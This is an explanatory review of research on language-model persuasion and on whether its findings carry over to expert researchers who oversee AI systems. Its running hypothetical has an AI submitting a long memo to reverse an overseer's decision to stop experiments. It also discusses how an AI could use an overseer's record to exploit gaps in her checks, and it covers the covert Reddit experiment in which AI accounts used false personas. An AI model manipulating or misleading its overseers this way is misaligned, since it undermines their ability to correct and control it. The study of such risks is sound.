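# Whether findings on language-model persuasiveness carry over to expert technical overseers

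## What the question is and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the effect of an AI system's arguments on what people believe or decide. Since 2023, researchers have measured it mainly with chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their participants were mostly members of the public, who chatted about politics, conspiracy theories or quiz questions and often changed their minds. An expert overseer, by contrast, has professional knowledge of a technical field and decides what an AI system working in that field should do next. AI systems now do a growing share of research work, while people still choose which lines of work continue. It is an open question whether the results from the public hold for expert overseers, and few studies have tested it directly.

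In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a machine-learning researcher oversees an AI system that runs experiments on a method for detecting dishonest answers from other models. After three weeks she stops the experiments because the method worked on small models but its effect shrank with each larger one. The next morning the AI submits a fifteen-page memo with sixty references, arguing that badly chosen test questions caused the decline, that a corrected run would show the effect again, and that the experiments should resume. The AI may be right, or it may have made a convincing case for a dead end. She has to decide now, but she may not learn for months which is true.

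Expert overseers may be less likely to give way to a model's arguments than members of the public chatting about tax policy, or they may be just as easy to sway. An experiment would support the first possibility if experts and non-experts met arguments of equal quality and the experts changed their minds clearly less. That comparison is hard to set up because a layperson has no view to defend on a technical topic such as detection methods, but researchers can instead test the same experts inside and outside their own field. Support for the second possibility would require a difference close to zero in a study large enough to rule out a difference that matters, since a small study could simply fail to detect one.

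The remaining possibility is overconfidence in resistance, meaning that experts are easier to persuade than they think. Researchers test this by asking experts beforehand how likely they are to change their minds, then observing what they do. Suppose experts expect 5% of their group to reverse a decision, and 15% do. These experts were overconfident regardless of how laypeople respond. If 30% of laypeople reverse under the same conditions, the experts were more resistant than the public, and if 15% do, they were equally resistant. So overconfidence can occur alongside either of the other answers.

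### The standard experiment

In most persuasion experiments, a participant rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks with a persuader, and rates the statement again. Researchers randomly assign participants to the persuader or a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design with ten British policy proposals. Conversations lasted a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

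The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. The control group matters because ratings can change without persuasion. People who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and some guess what the study is about. If the persuaded group goes from 40 to 53 and the control group from 40 to 43, the effect is 10 percentage points, not 13.

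The experts in that paper's title are the persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the AI systems changed more minds than they did. The people they tried to persuade came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A headline that AI "beats experts" at persuasion is therefore about who argues best, not evidence that experts are easy to persuade. Trials with physicians who received wrong AI advice bear far more directly on that question.

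An average shift also does not show how many people reversed a decision. Suppose three groups of ten researchers rate their agreement with the statement "this line of experiments should resume", that anyone whose rating is above 50 would resume the experiments, and that the control group's ratings do not change.

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average shift | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
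| A | all at 30 | all at 40 | 10 points | 0 of 10 |
| B | all at 30 | eight at 30, two at 80 | 10 points | 2 of 10 |
| C | all at 45 | all at 55 | 10 points | 10 of 10 |

All three groups show an effect of 10 points. For an overseer, the last column is what matters, because a researcher can move from 30 to 40 and have more doubts than before while the experiments stay off.

Published studies sometimes report both figures. In the first two of Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, the AI systems' average effect was 13.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of human persuaders. Readers couldn't calculate the 48% from the 13.9-point average. The 48% probably overstates the AI's effect, because some people near the middle of the scale would have crossed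 the midpoint when asked again, whatever they had talked about.

### Right and wrong changes of mind

Resistance to persuasion is the wrong thing to measure on its own, because the AI may be right. An overseer who never reversed a judgment would score perfectly on resistance, but she would also reject the AI's argument whenever it had found a real flaw in her reasoning. An overseer needs discernment, the ability to accept good arguments and reject bad ones. A reversal is correct when she gives up a wrong judgment for a right one, and false when she gives up a right judgment for a wrong one.

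Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this distinction into two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

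Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly discerning person scores 1 on each. When there are only two possible answers, the rate of false reversals is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

To compute the ratios, researchers have participants decide, see the advice, and then decide again. Without the first decision, researchers couldn't tell whether correct advice changed a person's mind or the person already had the right answer. They also couldn't tell whether the AI talked a competent person into a wrong answer or the person would have been wrong unaided. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because no one can tell who relied on whom. In the running case, the order to stop the experiments records the first decision and makes the disagreement clear.

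In another invented example, two overseers each receive 100 AI memoranda disputing their decisions. The AI is right in 50 and wrong in 50, and each overseer reverses 30 decisions. The first makes 27 correct reversals and 3 false ones, for a relative AI reliance of 54% and a relative self-reliance of 94%. The second makes 15 of each, for 30% and 70%. Counting only reversals would give both overseers the same score, even though the second was as likely to reverse when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

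Real participants can behave much like the colleague. Schemmer and colleagues paid 200 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. In the group that received bare advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%, which means that people gave in to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They were about equally stubborn whether the AI was right or wrong, so Schemmer and colleagues are too generous when they take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice to a high degree. Participants did have little ability to tell right advice from wrong, since on their own they judged 55.5% of the reviews correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

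Another group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. Its correct reversals rose to 38.9%, while false reversals were 30.5%, a change well within chance. The explanations therefore seem to have helped mainly where the AI was right. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data, explanations made people follow the AI more, and the increase did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. This matters a good deal for the researcher with the memorandum, because the memorandum is one long explanation.

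Many studies record less than this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched, but neither measure accounts for who was right. Where answers are numbers, some researchers use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move toward the AI's answer. This measure doesn't account for who was right either.

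The two ratios can be computed only when someone knows the right answer. That is possible for hotel reviews, but usually not for a decision about where research should go next. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts steering a body of research among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment goes systematically wrong. No one can score the researcher's decision until someone has run the experiments. The ratios also leave out an option that a sensible overseer might well choose, ordering a two-day check before deciding. And they credit a correct reversal even when a bad argument produced it.

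### How an overseer differs from a study participant

Even the studies that measure discernment have mostly tested laypeople. Raees and Papangelis found lay users or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 experiments. The researcher in the running case differs from these participants, and from those in the political studies, in at least seven ways, and not all of these differences help her.

- She knows the field. She can notice a misused method, or a reference that does not support the sentence it hangs on.
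- She starts from a firm view. She studied three weeks of results and gave an order, whereas a participant may never have thought about a policy before rating it. Firmness lowers the odds of a false reversal, but it lowers the odds of a correct one too.
- More depends on her choice: computing time, colleagues' work, perhaps her standing. The costliest decision in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity.
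- She has time to check, days if she wants them, and not 14 minutes. The advantage shrinks if twenty memoranda arrive in a week, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that reviewers may face pressure of that sort.
- She can open the logs and rerun an analysis. The AI system ran the experiments, however, and wrote the summaries, so she may be checking its case against evidence that it selected.
- She deals with the same system every day, while the persuaders and persuadees in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were strangers. A long run of good advice gives her a reason to trust the next piece, including the piece that is wrong.
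- The AI may know more than she does. It has seen every run and may have drawn on more of the literature than she has read. An expert's usual defence is to know more than the person arguing with her, and here she may not.

Most of the worry about overseers concerns the last two. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing argues that people picture persuasion as a salesman's pitch and so look for the wrong signs. In Rushing's example, a politician accepts a false accusation against a longtime adviser because it comes from an AI whose surprising claims have repeatedly proved true, and the lie looks no different from the AI's good advice.

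Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, raise a similar worry without assuming that the AI wants to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain in AI-written research will tend to be those that people are worst at catching. Some arguments may also rest on concepts that no human reviewer can follow. Hackenburg and colleagues mention in one sentence that AI systems might sway the people assigned to audit them. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers who study the danger and found sharp disagreement about how effective such persuasion would be.

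A commenter on Rushing's essay doubted that the problem is new. The commenter argued that governments have always had technical advisers, many of whom exaggerate the threats their own field studies or lean toward one political side. These advisers have real influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected much the same of AI, provided decision makers still understand enough, with help from rival advisers if needed, to avoid deferring completely. Rushing's essay gives reasons to doubt that they will, since people check less and less of what AI systems produce, and these systems increasingly select and summarize what people read. A researcher who works through the fifteen pages and the logs herself is in the position of a minister with a pushy adviser, but the comparison no longer fits if she asks the AI system for a one-page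 summary and decides from that.

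## Laboratory experiments on the public: debate, personalization and volume of information

Early experiments on persuasion by language models often focused on personalization, fitting an argument to the traits, beliefs or history of its reader. Human campaigners can usually tailor arguments only to broad groups, while a model can write a new message for every reader at almost no cost. An AI system that has worked with an overseer for months could personalize its arguments more closely, because it has a record of which ones she accepted and rejected. Larger experiments since 2025 have found only a small gain from personalization and a much larger gain from making more factual claims. An expert can, at least in principle, check those claims, so the second result may not carry over to her in the same way.

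### Early tests of personalized arguments

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues used ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3 to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular psychological traits. For example, one iPhone ad was written for an extraverted and enthusiastic reader and another for a reserved and quiet one. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, people often rated a message higher when it matched their personality, politics or moral values, although ads written for agreeable readers showed no such effect. In one sub-study, participants one standard deviation higher in extraversion were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert's ad. In a stricter sub-study, each person saw only one version of an ad. Matched messages again got better ratings, but they did not measurably change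 how much people said they would pay or donate.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured political opinions instead of ratings. Most of their 8,587 American participants read a message of about 200 words written by GPT-4 on one of four issues. Some messages were generic, some drew on up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation and party, and some drew on incorrect facts. Compared with a control group that read nothing, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 points, the correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and the wrongly targeted ones by 3.12. The difference between generic and correctly targeted messages was not statistically significant, and giving the model more facts did not measurably increase persuasion.

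*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence from a debate experiment. In it, 900 Americans debated in writing for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, taking randomly assigned sides on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

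GPT-4 with the six facts was the most persuasive opponent. Debating it, rather than a human without the facts, raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The increase in probability is smaller. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812), where 50% would mean no advantage. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over humans could have been due to chance, and humans who received the facts did no better than humans who did not.

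### Why the personalization results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Matz and colleagues relied mostly on ratings of messages, and people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their opinion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also relied mostly on ratings, and found that people thought political ads more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness to experience.

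The measured benefit of personalization also depends on the comparison message. Most of Matz and colleagues' sub-studies compared messages that suited the reader with messages written for other kinds of reader. A difference between the two can arise because the mismatched message does worse than a generic one, even if the matched message does no better. Hackenburg and Margetts's wrongly targeted messages had about half the effect of their generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, wrongly personalized appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one.

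Researchers disagreed about which traits to use for personalization. In a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz wrote that simple demographic facts were bound to fail and that personalization needs richer psychological information. Hackenburg and Margetts's *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) argues that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain them, though it agrees that richer data might produce a gain. The type of trait can't fully explain the differing results, because Salvi and colleagues found their effect with six demographic facts.

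A likelier explanation for Salvi and colleagues' result is that they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Knowing the opponent's age and party may help a persuader who has to choose a single point, whereas one who can make thirty points will probably include the one that suits this reader anyway. Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in style between GPT-4 with and without personal information about its opponent, and they suspected that the informed version had picked better issues to raise. Chance may also have contributed, since the direct comparison between the two versions involved only 150 debates with each and was only just significant (p = 0.04). In *Tailored Truths* (2025), another debate experiment, a personalized model moved people less than static arguments did, and a model did consistently better than static arguments only when it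 combined personalization with statistics.

Two later projects were large enough to detect a modest gain. For *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,681 Americans and had GPT-4 argue against their views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. A generic message, a message fitted to the reader and a six-turn argument each moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. Another version, in which the model interviewed people and offered no arguments of its own, was often the weakest.

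Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The simplest form of personalization they tried gave the model the participant's starting score and a written explanation of it, and others trained models on such explanations together with demographic and political facts. Personalization had a real but small effect, at least for political opinions and this kind of information, adding an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 points that models achieved without it. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

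### What an AI could do with an overseer's record

A person's political party, age and paragraph of reasons reveal little about how they judge evidence. An AI system that has worked with a researcher for a year could have much more useful information, such as which analyses she reran, whose results she took on trust and which mistakes she missed. None of these experiments gave a model such information. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that background information that is hard to obtain might succeed where demographic facts did not.

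The nearest test is the written explanation in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, which added less than a point. But the comparison model could also learn a person's reasons, since any model in a conversation learns them as soon as the person objects. The memo in the running case similarly disputes a particular order that the researcher gave for a known reason, so any competent version would personalize its reply enough to answer that reason, simply to be relevant.

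Her record would also reveal her habits. Suppose she always reruns the statistics but rarely checks how the test questions were chosen. A memo could then present sound statistics based on poorly chosen questions. This kind of tailoring would mainly produce false reversals, since avoiding her checks helps a correct argument less. The experiments on political opinions could not have detected this, because they measured how much people changed their views on questions with no agreed right answer.

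A warning might not protect her either. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings alongside political ads that matched their personality, and the matched ads kept their advantage. Matz and colleagues told some of the 471 participants in one sub-study that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, which also made no measurable difference. But an overseer, unlike the reader of an ad, can act on a warning by asking a colleague with different habits to read the memo.

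### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found larger effects when they changed what the models said. They told each model to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

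The extra claims were also less reliable. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make information up in one condition did not increase its persuasive effect. Errors probably increased because the model was making more claims.

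The same experiments contain a small example of what Bowkis and colleagues expect when developers train AI systems on human approval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's opinion most, then had it choose among at least twelve candidates at every turn. With openly available models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

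These experiments tested conversations, but the researcher in the running case is reading a document. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message, which moved them by 6.1 or 6.9 points depending on the model. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, but the two results are compatible. Their effects were only around 3 points, so a 41% improvement would have added little more than 1 point, which their design could not reliably detect. A memo may well persuade less than a conversation of equal substance. But the researcher's fifteen pages contain far more than a 200-word message, and none of these experiments tested anything that long.

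### AI against trained persuaders

In 2025 it was still unclear whether AI persuades better than people. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants, and GPT-4's were at least as persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). Both could still have been very persuasive, because this average measures only the difference between them.

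The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues is also weak evidence about current systems, because its search ended in May 2025 and five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Results varied a lot between studies, and only one study used personalization. In an analysis that accounted for several study features together, AI performed better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis estimated six quantities from twelve data points, so this result is at most a hint.

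The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much stronger human opponents. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies everyone argued about. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Top performers could win £1,000. The table gives each group's persuasive effect and the AI systems' lead over it, both in percentage points.

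| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople who did best in a tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

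The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group only with the AI systems from its own experiment, the gap fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. The last two rows show the gap barely narrowing, but they come from slightly different calculations. The debaters themselves improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

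No individual human persuader did as well as the AI average. The best was estimated at 9.9 points, 4.0 below that average. AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policies and in nearly every subgroup of participants, though its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. AI also had a larger effect on donations. Participants who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

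To find out why the AI systems were more persuasive than coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI in one condition to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

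The average number of claims also explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Restricting the AI lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well they felt understood.

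The experiment shows that length and speed together matter, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. It can't show which matters more, since both changed at once. The evidence that the number of claims is the cause is weaker, because nobody varied that number while keeping length and speed the same. Longer replies also leave more room for explanation and answering objections.

Participants showed almost no ability to tell individual false claims from true ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned as much from one as from the other. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). However, participants had no special training in the subject and only a short conversation on which to base their judgments.

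### Whether many claims would persuade an expert

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. The three reasons have quite different implications for an expert.

Each claim may add a little to the case. If so, an expert should be persuaded less than a layperson, because she already knows many of the claims and has taken them into account. She will also recognize some of the false ones. But the memo's claims about the experiments it describes would be as new to her as claims about tax policy are to a member of the public.

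More claims may also raise the chance of including one that this particular person finds convincing. Expertise offers less protection against this, and it isn't obvious that it should. Sending a researcher sixty references instead of a few increases the chance that one is new to her and ought to change her mind, but also the chance that one looks decisive to someone with her training and is wrong.

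Finally, people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Experts have little need of this shortcut when they have a free day, but they may well use it when they have twenty memoranda to answer by Friday, and take a long list of references as a sign of careful work.

The overseer's main advantage is that she can check the memo's claims, but how much that helps depends on how common the errors are. Suppose the memo's sixty references each support one claim, and she has time to check ten of them at random. If 18 of the 60 claims are false, the 30% rate that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated for an AI built to be as persuasive as possible, she has about a 98% chance of finding at least one false claim. Once she has found one or two, she will probably distrust the rest. But if 59 claims are true and the argument rests on the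 single false one, ten random checks will miss it 83% of the time, leaving her more confident in the memo than before.

Making many claims with little care for accuracy worked on the public but would probably fail against an expert who checks them, while a long and mostly accurate memo might succeed. Real experts choose which claims to check. The researcher would start with those the conclusion depends on, such as the claim that badly chosen test questions caused the decline. Her success then depends on whether she can identify them, which is harder in a fifteen-page document with fifty-nine other claims, even if all of those are true.

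Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may have left participants little chance to think of counterarguments. Speed matters less for a researcher reading a memo, because she can read it as slowly as she likes. She loses some of that advantage if she replies with questions and the AI answers each one with another page within seconds, because the exchange is then much like the conversations in the experiments.

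### How long the effect lasts

The effects shrank over time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In the 2026 project, 2,782 people rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

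This limit matters for political campaigns, because a voter persuaded in March may have returned to their old view by November. It protects an overseer much less, because she may read the memo in the morning and restart the experiments that afternoon, while she is still persuaded. By the time her doubts return, the system may have used months of computing time, and other work may depend on the results. Her doubts may also return more slowly than a voter's, because the memo stays on file and the AI can repeat its argument whenever she hesitates.

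She could require a waiting period between reading such a memo and acting on it. Whether that would help depends on how much of the effect disappears within days, but neither project measured opinions again until at least a month later.

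## Online-forum and field studies

Participants in the laboratory experiments had agreed to consider the arguments researchers showed them, but people in everyday settings can skip an argument or stop reading halfway through. Some studies in these settings have found large effects and others almost none, and much of the difference seems to come from whether people paid attention to the argument. An overseer can't easily ignore the AI system she supervises, so the studies in which people paid attention may be more relevant to her.

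### The Zurich experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on the website Reddit with almost four million members. A user posts an opinion with reasons and invites others to argue against it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. If a reply changes the poster's view, even in part, the poster awards it a "delta", named after the mathematical symbol for change.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum without telling its users or moderators. According to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In each one, the system drafted sixteen replies, a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the draft.

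| Condition | What the reply was based on | Comments that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | the post alone | 16.8% (12–23%) |
| Personalized | the post and the poster's inferred traits | 18.0% (13–25%) |
| Community aligned | the post, with a GPT-4o model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% (5–14%) |
| Human baseline | direct replies by ordinary users | 2.7% (2–3%) |

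For the personalized replies, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The rate for these replies was 1.2 points higher than for generic ones, a difference well within chance. With about 160 posts in each condition, the experiment could not have detected a gain of a few points. Its result is therefore consistent with the small benefit of personalization in the larger laboratory experiments, but adds little evidence for it.

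The gap between AI and human comments is harder to dismiss, but the headline rates probably exaggerate it. The researchers dropped 583 of their 1,061 posts because the posts had since been deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7%. This is lower than the headline rates, probably because it includes comments on deleted posts, where few posters would have stayed to award a delta. The researchers also randomized posts only among the three AI conditions, so the human baseline is whatever users happened to write, including hasty one-line replies.

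A comparison with individual users partly answers that last objection. The generic AI comments earned deltas at a higher rate than about 96% of the forum's most practised arguers, those who already had at least 30 deltas. The abstract describes these users as experts, but like the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, they were doing the persuading, not being persuaded.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study, and according to the abstract, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) quotes Reddit's chief legal officer calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts. The principal investigator received a formal warning,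 and the researchers abandoned the study before publishing a full paper. The remaining record is the short abstract, written while the experiment was running, and an archive of the comments that Reddit let the moderators release.

### What a delta measures

A delta shows that a poster publicly credited a comment with changing their view, but not how much the view changed. Like an average shift in ratings, it need not mean a reversed decision. In a discussion that the Zurich researchers reproduce, a user proposes higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. One delta goes to a reply that raised factors the user had ignored, and another to a reply arguing for higher pay for all teachers, but the user never says that the original proposal was wrong.

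A delta also doesn't show whether the poster was right to change their mind, and since most posts concern matters of opinion, nobody can determine this. Posters also choose to come to the forum, and people who want to hear the other side are presumably easier to persuade. The delta rate therefore can't be used to estimate how easily AI persuades the public, let alone overseers. It does show that AI arguments can persuade unpaid people who have written out their own views.

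The AI accounts also used false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or group membership, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, lists a rape victim and a trauma counselor among the false personas. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic because it was done without consent, which an AI system trying to gain power would not ask for either.

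Such a system could not use the same lies on an overseer, who knows that an AI wrote the memo. But 75% of the comments cited outside sources such as research reports and laws, which made this the most common appeal to authority. An AI system can cite such sources to an overseer just as easily, and it can cite the experiments it ran as a kind of experience of its own. The overseer can check both, whereas a poster could not check whether a stranger had really worked as a counselor.

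Knowing that the persuader is an AI may not by itself do much to help people resist it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants talked to a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. An overseer has more reason to argue, since her AI system will change its plans if she insists. But she can insist without arguing, and then she may never work out her own objections to the memo.

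Knowing that the AI is trying to persuade seems to help more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues. A label had only a small effect, but disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. An overseer can see that intent when an AI openly requests a reversal in a memo, but may miss it in a routine progress report that favours one line of research.

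### OpenAI's test on the same forum

OpenAI has used r/ChangeMyView to test its models without posting there. The *o3-mini system card*, a report on that model's abilities and risks, describes how staff collected old posts with persuasive human replies and had models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply, from a person or a model, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these ratings.

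GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile, meaning that a randomly chosen reply from the model had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. The original posters never saw the models' replies, and the evaluators rated arguments against someone else's opinion. The test therefore measures how persuasive an argument looks to a third party, not whether it changes the mind of the person who holds the view.

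GPT-4o's score of about 78 in an earlier version of this test and the AI's 98th percentile in the Zurich experiment measure different things. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich researchers compared the AI's average success with the averages of individual users. An AI that is slightly more persuasive on average than every user would rank first by the Zurich measure but still lose many comparisons between single replies. Linch takes the gap between the two results as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do, but the same model could score 80 on one measure and 98 on the other while being equally persuasive in both settings.

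At the time of the test, persuasion was one of the dangers OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is too risky to release. OpenAI rated o3-mini "Medium" because its writing was about as persuasive as human writing but no better than that of the best human writers. In April 2025, OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. The new version covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

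In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", the dangers it studies but does not yet track. The research category "Undermining Safeguards" covers deceiving people and sabotaging safety measures, and might include an AI system that talked its overseer out of a correct decision. But the measures OpenAI lists for persuasion itself mostly concern elections and propaganda, and a ban on political campaigning does not protect a researcher from a misleading memo. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in 2026, after a model came close to OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking.

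### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the most direct comparison of covert and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

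Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

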